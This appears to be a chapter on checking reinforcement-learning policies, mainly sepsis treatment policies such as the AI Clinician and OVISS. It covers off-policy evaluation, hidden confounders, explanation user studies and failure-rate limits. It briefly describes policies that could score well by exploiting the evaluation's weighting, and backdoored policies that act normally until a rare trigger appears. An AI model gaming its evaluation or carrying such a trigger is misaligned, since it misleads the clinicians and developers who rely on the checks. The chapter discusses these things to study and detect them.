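Suppose a treatment involves ten yes-or-no decisions, and clinicians choose each option half the time. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The probability that a clinician matches all ten of its choices is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and every other record gets a weight of 0 because it contains at least one action that the policy would never take. About ten of 10,000 records would therefore have a nonzero weight.

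If ten records match and eight of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%. But if 14 records happened to match, with 12 survivors, the same formula would give an impossible 123%. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which gives 12/14, or 86%. It introduces some bias in small samples, and it still relies on only the few matching records. Eight survivors out of ten are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

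When the weights are unequal, a few patients can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 90 and the other nine have weights of 10 each, it falls to 180² / 9,000, or 3.6, so the estimate is about as uncertain as an ordinary average over three or four patients.

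### How few patients remain

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted the test patients with a non-zero importance weight when evaluating a sepsis policy that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports effective sample sizes for a policy that doses a sedative, and Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, reports them for a policy that selects drugs after a stroke.

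| Policy | Patients in the records | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, learned policy | 3,855 | 25 |
| Sepsis, always the clinicians' commonest action | 3,855 | 167 |
| Sedative, original patients | 2,531 | 3 |
| Sedative, external patients | 274 | 8 |
| Stroke drugs | 44,894 | about 94 |

In the second row, even a deterministic policy that imitates doctors as closely as possible matches few whole histories, because doctors' decisions vary. The stroke policy makes only two decisions per patient, but doctors rarely choose some of its options. If a policy twice chose a treatment that doctors give to 2% of patients, it would match one record in 2,500.

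The patients who remain also tend to have shorter stays, since a short stay gives a doctor fewer chances to disagree with the policy. In the sepsis data, patients who matched the learned policy stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. This selection can produce badly misleading results. With one estimator, Gottesman and colleagues found that never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be better than both the doctors' decisions and the learned policy. Only untreated patients match that policy, and most of them went untreated because they were not very ill. In theory, the rare untreated patient who was very ill would receive a huge weight and correct the balance, but a sample of this size may not include one.

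Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do. If doctors agree with the policy 95% of the time at each of 13 decisions, about half the records match it at all 13. At 80% agreement, 5.5% do. But a policy so close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

They also suggest letting the policy recommend several actions with different probabilities. In the ten-decision example, giving the preferred option a probability of 0.8 instead of 1 raises the effective sample from ten records to about 460. This suits a decision-support system, which can show a doctor more than one reasonable option. However, the result then applies to the policy with varied recommendations, not to one that always recommends its first choice.

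### Filling the gaps with a model

An analyst can instead fit a model to the records and use it to predict what would have happened. Such estimates vary less but tend to be optimistic. In the sepsis data, the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 per interval. Over an average stay of 13 intervals, a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 0.95¹³ × 100, or 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be much shorter.

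Fitted Q-evaluation is a less ambitious kind of model. It trains a network to satisfy

Q(s,a) = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

for every recorded step, where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action that the policy under evaluation would take there. It can use every step of every record, including those of patients whose treatment never matched the policy. But if no doctor took action π(s′) in states like s′, the network has to guess its value. The guesses are at least fitted for evaluation. Rhee found that reading the value straight from a policy's own Q-network gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large, so a policy's own Q-values are poor evidence of its benefit.

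Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports both a doubly robust estimate and a fitted one. It treats agreement between them as more informative than either alone, because extreme weights distort the doubly robust estimate and bad extrapolation distorts the fitted one. This is sensible, but both estimates come from the same charts, so they can agree and still be wrong if the charts omit something important.

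### The AI Clinician

The best-known case is a sepsis policy called the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions to one American teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and gave the policy 25 combinations of doses to choose from every four hours, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. They built 500 versions from different groupings of the patients, estimated the value of each with weighted importance sampling, and selected the one with the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

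In those hospitals, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose the further the doses diverged in either direction.

The estimated gain is suspiciously large. Ignoring discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital.

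The mortality pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had warned about such plots earlier the same year. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own sepsis policy and found the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. A policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anybody also produced U shapes, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. For a policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses. Most of the available doses are so small compared with the highest one that many other policies produce nearly the same plot.

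### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the original paper's 500 versions. They also built their own version from 5,366 patients, using one-hour steps. It had a high estimated value, but for one patient it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target of 65.

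Their explanation was that the evaluation ignores hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians. If the policy would have treated the patient differently, the record gets almost no weight, so the death barely counts against the policy. Jeter and colleagues suggest that the policy could learn to exploit this by disagreeing with doctors about difficult patients. The policy could not have learned this directly, because its doses came from the 750-state model, not the importance weights. But the developers used those weights to choose among 500 candidate policies, which could have favoured versions whose disagreements happened to remove deaths from the estimate.

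In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers replied that the critics had used a different model, a small part of the data and only patients who had received both drugs, and that one patient proves nothing about the AI Clinician. These objections are fair. The developers agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, since it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. This makes it unlikely that the AI Clinician is effectively a no-treatment policy. However, the patients whose care matched its recommendations may still have been atypical, which an analyst would check by looking at which patients received the large weights.

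Two other numbers in the reply are less reassuring than they seem. Simulations with the 750-state model gave a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%, but the simulated patients received the clinicians' treatment, so the match does not test the model's predictions for the AI Clinician's treatment. The developers also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had. Even at 5%, only one record in 8,000 would match the recommendations three times in a row.

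A policy can be badly wrong where doctors have tried few alternatives. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to give minimal treatment to the very sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored an option with no recorded bad results. The recommendations also depended heavily on arbitrary choices. When the researchers regrouped the same patients into 100 clusters from a different random start, the new policy matched the old one on only 26% of treatment choices.

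### Looking at the doses instead of the outcomes

Records are better suited to a simpler test, in which an analyst queries the policy at every recorded state and looks for recommendations that experts consider dangerous or that doctors rarely make. This test does not require estimating patients' survival.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, who included some of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four hazards and searched 984,269 recorded decision points for them. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in mm Hg.

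| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

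Clinicians made at least one hazardous decision at 21,489 points and the AI Clinician at 20,079, about 7% fewer. The AI Clinician did better on three hazards, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced the count to 18,929.

The test needed no importance weights and found something a developer could act on. But the improvement over clinicians is modest, and the retrained policy still made nearly 19,000 recommendations that its developers classed as unsafe. The significance tests also treat decision points as independent, although many come from the same patient.

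Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may have been correct. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may raise blood pressure deliberately, and dying patients whose doctors had stopped treating low pressure. Doctors also tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A disagreement between the policy and a doctor therefore needs expert review, though the expert often cannot tell from the charts alone who was right.

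### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Missing reasons are a bigger problem when an analyst tries to estimate outcomes. For example, 200 patients might have identical charts, but half look ill at the bedside and half look well, and nobody records this. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the 100 who look ill and to 20 of the 100 who look well. The drug lowers mortality from 40% to 30% in the first group and from 10% to 5% in the second.

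In the records, 25 of the 100 treated patients die (24 who looked ill and one who looked well), compared with 16 of the 100 untreated patients (eight from each group), so the drug appears to increase mortality. Importance sampling does not help, because the charts are identical and every patient had the same recorded chance of treatment. It would estimate mortality at 25% for a policy that always treats and 16% for one that never does, whereas the true figures are 17.5% and 25%. More records would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

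Statisticians call a hidden influence on both treatment and outcome an unmeasured confounder. Researchers cannot prove from patient records alone that there isn't one, so they estimate how strong it would have to be to overturn their result.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in the medical journal JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision than the AI Clinician's. Patients in septic shock normally receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the OVISS policy decides only whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

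| | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the policy would earn 31 more points of reward than the recorded care (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours when care matched the policy with hours when it did not, giving extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition. Care that matched the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

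The study's E-value indicates how easily a hidden factor could explain this. Because death was common, the standard method first takes the square root of the odds ratio to approximate a ratio of risks, which gives 0.9. If r is the inverse of that, 1.11, then

E = r + √(r(r − 1)) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it was 1.46 times as common with matching care and improved the chance of survival by the same ratio. A ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists plausible factors missing from the data, including prompt antibiotics and control of the source of infection.

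Kalimouttou and colleagues ran an unusually wide set of checks, with mixed results. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. They also tested an outcome that treatment cannot affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. The odds ratio should have been 1 but was 1.17, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.44. This result is compatible with no bias, but also with a bias as large as the reported benefit.

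According to Murray and colleagues, the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 point whenever the norepinephrine dose falls, so enough small reductions could outweigh a death. They also argue that the simple rules OVISS used for comparison, such as waiting until norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, start vasopressin too late to provide a strong comparison. A rule that starts it at 0.25 would be a fairer test of whether a learned policy is needed. The benefit is also larger than randomised trials suggest. Those trials found a relative risk of death of 0.95 with vasopressin-type drugs, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04.

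Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, interprets similar evidence differently. Patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, which Rimawi attributes to how ill they were by then, not to the timing. Severity and timing are hard to separate in records because patients whose doctors wait for a high dose have usually got worse.

### When the reward hides the bias

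A large E-value doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. Rhee used a Korean registry of 20 hospitals to evaluate policies for choosing among six drug treatments after a stroke. Under one common kind of reward, the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37, which looks very secure by the usual standards.

The problem was the reward, which depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Suppose a patient with a severe stroke is expected to score 4 but scores 3, while a patient with a mild stroke is expected to score 1 but scores 2. If the reward is minus the score divided by 6, the first patient's reward is −0.50 and the second's is −0.33, even though the first did better than expected and the second did worse. Much of the reward therefore reflects how ill patients were on arrival,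 so a policy can appear good because its recommendations are associated with patients who were less ill.

Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information collected before treatment, then used only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. In the example, the rewards become +0.17 and −0.17. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. By Rhee's estimate, this adjustment can also remove about a quarter of a genuine benefit, but the advantage fell by three quarters. The E-value did not reveal the problem because it concerns factors missing from the records, and stroke severity was recorded.

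### Records from other hospitals

Testing a policy on another hospital's records can reveal that it has learned one hospital's quirks. Practice varies a great deal between hospitals. In OVISS, clinicians at the California hospitals typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those at a Pennsylvania hospital group waited until 0.6. These differences are useful because they mean similar patients received different treatments.

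Records from many hospitals do not remove a bias that every hospital shares. Doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients, so an analysis that confuses the effect of severity with the effect of treatment can be wrong in the same way across 227 hospitals. The AI Clinician's higher score in 128 hospitals has the same limitation.

A study can report results from a second country without testing its original policy there. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) extends a study of American patients to 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The Dutch database lacked several of the original variables, including two measures of blood clotting, so the researchers rebuilt their reward model using only variables found in both databases. They applied that model unchanged in Amsterdam but trained new treatment policies there. The results are evidence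 that the training method works in a second place, but they don't show that a hospital in Amsterdam could safely use the American policy.

The field also reuses a few public databases. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a steroid policy on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU. OVISS used both databases for its external tests. Each new test becomes less independent as researchers develop and compare methods on the same patients more often.

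Even when a policy does well on records from another hospital, those records describe patients whom doctors treated. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a policy in use changes which conditions patients reach next, and may bring them into states where its model is unreliable. It recommends testing across different hospitals, years, staffing levels, treatment protocols and recording systems.

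### From records to the bedside

Old records can also give a policy information that would arrive too late in actual use. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Clinician used some laboratory results that would not have been immediately available to the doctors. Running the system on live data with its recommendations hidden would expose this problem without risk to patients.

Neither the records nor a silent run can show how doctors respond to advice, because the doctors see none in either case. The response can be substantial. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive-care doctors written patient cases, some with the AI Clinician's suggested doses. Seeing a suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour. When the suggested dose was higher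 than doctors would normally give, their prescriptions also differed more from each other.

Nagendran and colleagues report that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way in 2023. Such studies are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI for sepsis treatment as retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses.

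*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that is testing one such hypothesis, though not the policy that suggested it. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate, in random order, between advising doctors to add vasopressin when other vasopressors reach 0.1 µg/kg/min and advising them to wait until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the order is random, differences in how ill patients are should even out, including those that nobody records. Doctors can ignore the advice, so the trial measures the effect of recommending a threshold, not of enforcing one. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support OVISS's general preference for starting early. Testing whether its hour-by-hour recommendations are better than a fixed threshold would require a trial of the policy itself.

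## Whether explanations help people predict the policy

Clips, cluster graphs, decision trees and heat maps help an inspection only if people can interpret them correctly. Someone who has studied them should be better than someone who hasn't at predicting the policy's next action, finding its faults or telling when to overrule it. An explanation with high fidelity can still fail this test if readers draw the wrong conclusions from it.

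Many studies measure something easier than prediction. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) asked participants which of two explanations they found more helpful, although it let them see what the policy did next so that they could judge accuracy. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested prediction separately, then gave participants a questionnaire on satisfaction and trust. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants ranked the parts of the reward by their priority for the policy, a task with a correct answer.

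### Ratings and right answers

People are poor judges of how well they understand a policy. For *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) trained four policies to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions. Each question showed a moment from the game with one of four kinds of explanation, and the participant had to pick the policy's goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

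| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the policy in similar situations | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Chart and written summary of the rewards the network predicts | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants did no better with saliency maps than by guessing, yet they rated their understanding of the maps higher than their understanding of the reward summaries, which had helped them more. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the videos. Across participants, average confidence hardly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.16). An earlier survey in the same thesis had relied on ratings alone, and Towers now concludes that ratings measure people's preferences among explanations rather than how well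 the explanations work.

The videos had an advantage because they showed the policy playing, while the other explanations described a single moment. But participants who watched them recognised the policy that was trying to die in only 44% of answers, which would worry an inspector. They most often mistook it for the policy that hunts ghosts, probably because both run towards ghosts. Participants who saw reward summaries did slightly better, at 50.5%, since this was the only policy with negative rewards. Those who saw saliency maps recognised it in 16% of answers.

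### Which clips to show

The choice of clips can affect how well people judge a policy. Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries on 88 people in two experiments, using Ms. Pac-Man policies trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants saw summaries of two policies and chose the one they would want to play for them. HIGHLIGHTS had a much larger advantage over clips from the start of the game than over random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest and strongest policies, which should have been the easiest comparison. This may be because the strongest policy took more risks early on. In one comparison, HIGHLIGHTS improved participants' choices without increasing their confidence.

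Those policies used a simple formula with seven features. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) repeated the test with deep networks and added saliency maps. They trained one Pacman policy on the normal score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught. They ranked moments by the gap between the best and second-best actions, instead of the best and worst, because the game has nine actions and the policies rarely tried some of them.

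One study divided 133 online participants into four groups, which saw clips chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without maps. Participants judged which policy was better in each of three pairs. They also picked the objects they thought mattered most to each policy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones.

| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips |
|---|---|---|
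| Better policy chosen, without maps | 54% | 70% |
| Better policy chosen, with maps | 65% | 71% |
| Object score, without maps | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Object score, with maps | 0.73 | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without maps did little better than a coin toss. Well-chosen clips raised scores significantly in both tasks. People were also more satisfied with those clips when describing strategies, so the explanations people prefer are sometimes the ones that improve their performance. The maps made no significant difference. They may have helped people describe a policy's strategy in their own words, but with random clips they may have distracted people from the important objects.

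An explanation that helps people choose the better of two policies may not help them find faults in the one they choose. In the earlier example, a summary that omits sepsis patient B could help a doctor pick the stronger policy without showing its worst error.

### What readers make of a heat map

One common way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and record how much the action probabilities change. Suppose a Breakout policy moves left with probability 0.7. If blurring the ball lowers this to 0.4 and blurring a corner of the wall lowers it to 0.69, the ball appears bright on the map and the corner faint. Other methods hide whole objects, calculate the output's sensitivity to each pixel, or work backwards through the network's layers, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does.

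A saliency map shows only locations, so the reader has to supply the reasons. Of the 46 published claims that Atrey and colleagues collected, 40 used the map to propose what the policy had learned or why it acted as it did. One was that a policy had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues tested explanations about tunnels in Breakout and about the score and the enemies in Amidar, and their interventions did not support them. They also point out that blurring a patch creates an image the game would never produce, so the network's response may be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal play.

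Different methods can also give different explanations of the same policies. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four methods on policies for a custom version of Pong. LRP placed most of the importance on the game's objects, while the other three placed more than 60% on the background. The paper counts this in LRP's favour, but if a policy did use the background, the other three methods' maps would be more accurate. Huber and colleagues found that the maps from their own version of LRP did not distinguish between actions, so those maps cannot help anyone predict which action comes next.

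In two studies that tested prediction directly, explanations gave people little or no help. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants predicted Pacman's moves equally well from maps of important objects and from plain screenshots. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested image classifiers rather than policies. Participants learned about some features the classifier was sensitive to from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but the maps gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

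Knowing what a network is sensitive to can still be a useful start. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested people on a Breakout policy that had learned to rely on hint pixels planted on the screen. After watching ordinary video, 67.7% of participants thought the policy mainly used the ball, but after watching the same video with saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. One of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) had used a saliency map to find that a StarCraft II policy was focusing on useless background, and had then fixed the algorithm.

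In both cases the map highlighted something a good player would have no reason to look at. Maps did not help with the Pong policies that Blüml and colleagues studied, because people expect to see the opponent's paddle highlighted.

Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and stating each one so that an experiment can test it. In their Breakout test, they hypothesised that the bricks are salient because the policy has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and so aims the ball there.

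### Finding planted faults

Researchers can measure how well people find faults in a policy by planting a fault and counting how many people find it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) combined pairs of highway-driving policies. A normal policy drove until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane below another car, and then a second policy took over. In one pair the second policy preferred the top lane, and in the other it tried to hit other cars.

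ASQ-IT lets people search recorded episodes for clips of specific behavior. They use menus to set a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition in between, for example "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another car throughout". The tool translates this into a logical formula and finds matching clips. In a first study, 40 people without AI training answered six multiple-choice questions that matched queries to clips or descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six.

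Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning then looked for the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance. When asked to pick the trigger from a list of four, all eight ASQ-IT users queried the options and found the right one. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users had to wait for each option to appear in a clip, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

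In a harder task without a list, participants saw two clips of the colliding policy, guessed the trigger and then checked their guess with their tool. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their answers, four of them for the better. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user changed her answer, and her new one was worse.

The result makes sense, since a person who suspects a trigger can ask to see it. But users could describe the planted triggers with the ASQ-IT menus, and real faults may depend on something the menus leave out, such as speed or distance from other cars, both of which participants in the first study asked for. The tool also searches only recorded episodes, so it has no clips of situations the policy never reached.

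Wu and colleagues planted faults by overriding a policy's action at ten moments in a driving simulation and ten in StarCraft II. Their system, LangXRL, hides each object in the scene and measures how much the action probabilities change. It then fills in a sentence that names the most influential object, the action and its likely effect. Users can also edit the observation and see how the policy reacts. Participants compared LangXRL with a system that had learned from explanations written by people watching the policy.

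In the driving task, seven developers found 61 of the 70 planted actions (87.1%) with LangXRL and 66.2% with the other system. The second figure must have a different basis or contain an error, because no whole number of actions out of 70 gives 66.2%. In a later test, participants drove one of the cars themselves. They reached their destination in 90.3% of episodes after using LangXRL and 68.4% after using the other system. Every participant used both systems, and the paper does not mention varying the order. If LangXRL came second, practice may explain part of the gain in both tests.

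An overridden action is also easier to spot than a genuine mistake. LangXRL calculates influence from the policy's own action probabilities, which did not produce the planted action, so the explanation and the action often don't match. One developer said that something must be wrong if the system highlights low health but the unit attacks. When the policy itself makes a mistake, the explanation and the bad action come from the same computation and may match. Better evidence comes from the 33 driving decisions that LangXRL users reported even though nobody had planted them. Other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal.

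### Following bad advice

When a system advises people, a convincing explanation can persuade them to accept a wrong recommendation. One of the practitioners Wu and colleagues interviewed warned that users without patience or background knowledge tend to believe explanations and rely on them too much. Another described a system whose explanation for a car's acceleration was that the next traffic light was about to turn green. The practitioner suspected that the car sped up because the road went downhill. If so, a driver who believed the explanation would wrongly think the policy could anticipate light changes, and might trust it at the next junction.

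Amitai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that people over-rely on AI recommendations even when they come with explanations. They suggest that letting users explore may reduce this over-reliance, but their own experiments did not test the idea because participants received no recommendations.

To measure over-reliance, an experiment needs some recommendations that the experimenter knows are wrong. Suppose doctors follow 80% of an adviser's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, and that explanations raise these figures to 95% and 70%. Suppose also that doctors who reject a wrong recommendation choose correctly, and those who reject a correct one choose incorrectly. If the adviser is right 80% of the time in the study, explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 76% to 82%. At a hospital where the adviser is right only half the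 time, the same explanations lower it from 70% to 62.5%. An experiment should therefore report separately how often people follow correct and wrong advice.

Nagendran and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning adviser, the AI Clinician. They measured the average shift in doses, which shows that doctors respond to the advice but not whether they can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is more reassuring because physicians improved on the recommendations they saw, but its adviser was not a reinforcement-learning policy.

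### Lay participants and experts

The larger studies mostly tested members of the public on Pacman, so it is unclear how far their results apply to specialists. In Towers's experiment, neither AI experience nor knowing the game well made much difference. Participants with AI experience were right 33.0% of the time, and those without it 36.2%. In Huber and colleagues' study, however, participants with AI expertise chose the better policy more often when they had saliency maps, which may mean that raw maps suit developers better than end users. But only 17 such people completed that task, divided into groups of four or five.

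Professional knowledge could help or hinder people's predictions. An intensive-care doctor may recognise a dangerous dose without any explanation, but can also think of a medical reason for almost any dose, much as researchers found reasons for the bright spots on saliency maps. Experience with the system may matter too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study long-term use and that first impressions of the interface may have influenced their results.

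Developers can run the prediction test on their own future users before deployment. They show doctors a set of patient states that includes known failures, give half the doctors the explanations, and ask everyone to predict the policy's recommendation before revealing it. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct takes about 350 independent answers in each group. If each doctor answers ten questions, that means 35 doctors per group, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same doctor tend to be correlated.

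## What the checks can say about untested situations

If a policy runs thousands of times without a failure, an analyst can estimate an upper limit on how often it will fail in untested cases, as long as those cases come from the same source as the tests. Cases in actual use often come from a different source, and predictions about them depend on further assumptions that may be wrong.

### The limit after a clean run

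Suppose a policy fails in a proportion p of cases. A random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the policy's failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the true rate is below 0.1% also depends on how likely a bad policy was before testing, so it is not necessarily 95%.

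By this formula, showing that a system is very safe takes a lot of testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles without one. To show that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without causing an accident.

The tests also have to be independent. The 70 identical Breakout episodes that Sequeira and Gervasio recorded count as only one test. The limit applies only to the mix of cases as a whole. If only 30 of the 3,000 simulated patients have kidney failure, the limit for those patients is about 10%.

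Retesting weakens the result too. Suppose developers produce 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and run 3,000 fresh tests on each. The chance that at least one version passes every test is 64%. If the developers release that version and report only its results, the limit they quote will be too optimistic.

### When real cases differ from test cases

Suppose a policy always fails for one kind of patient and never for anyone else. These patients make up 0.1% of the test cases but 5% of the cases at the hospital that buys the system, which specialises in their condition.

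The policy fails in 0.1% of test cases, so it has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the analyst will calculate an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, which is correct for the test cases. At the hospital, the policy fails in 5% of cases, 50 times that limit. Testing it on 59 cases drawn from the hospital's own patients would have had the same 95% chance of revealing at least one failure as the 3,000 tests did.

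An analyst can allow for such a shift if its size is known. The overall failure rate is a sum over kinds of case, in which each kind contributes its share of cases times the policy's chance of failing on it. If no kind is more than k times as common in use as in testing, no term in the sum can grow by more than a factor of k. The limit on the failure rate in use is therefore

3k/n

In the example, k is 50 and the limit is 150/3,000, or 5%. If a kind of case never appears in the tests, k is infinite and there is no limit.

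### Different policies with identical test results

A policy's behaviour on the tested cases does not logically determine what it will do elsewhere. For any sepsis policy and any finite list of tested patient states, there is another possible policy that recommends the same dose as the first in every state on the list and the maximum dose everywhere else, so the two would get identical test results.

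Training is unlikely to produce anything so peculiar, but it does produce pairs of policies that diverge in more natural ways, such as Déletang and colleagues' two maze policies, one of which follows the floor and the other the pill. Someone who tampers with training can also cause divergence deliberately, by making a policy behave normally until a rare trigger appears.

### The policy that ignored the coin

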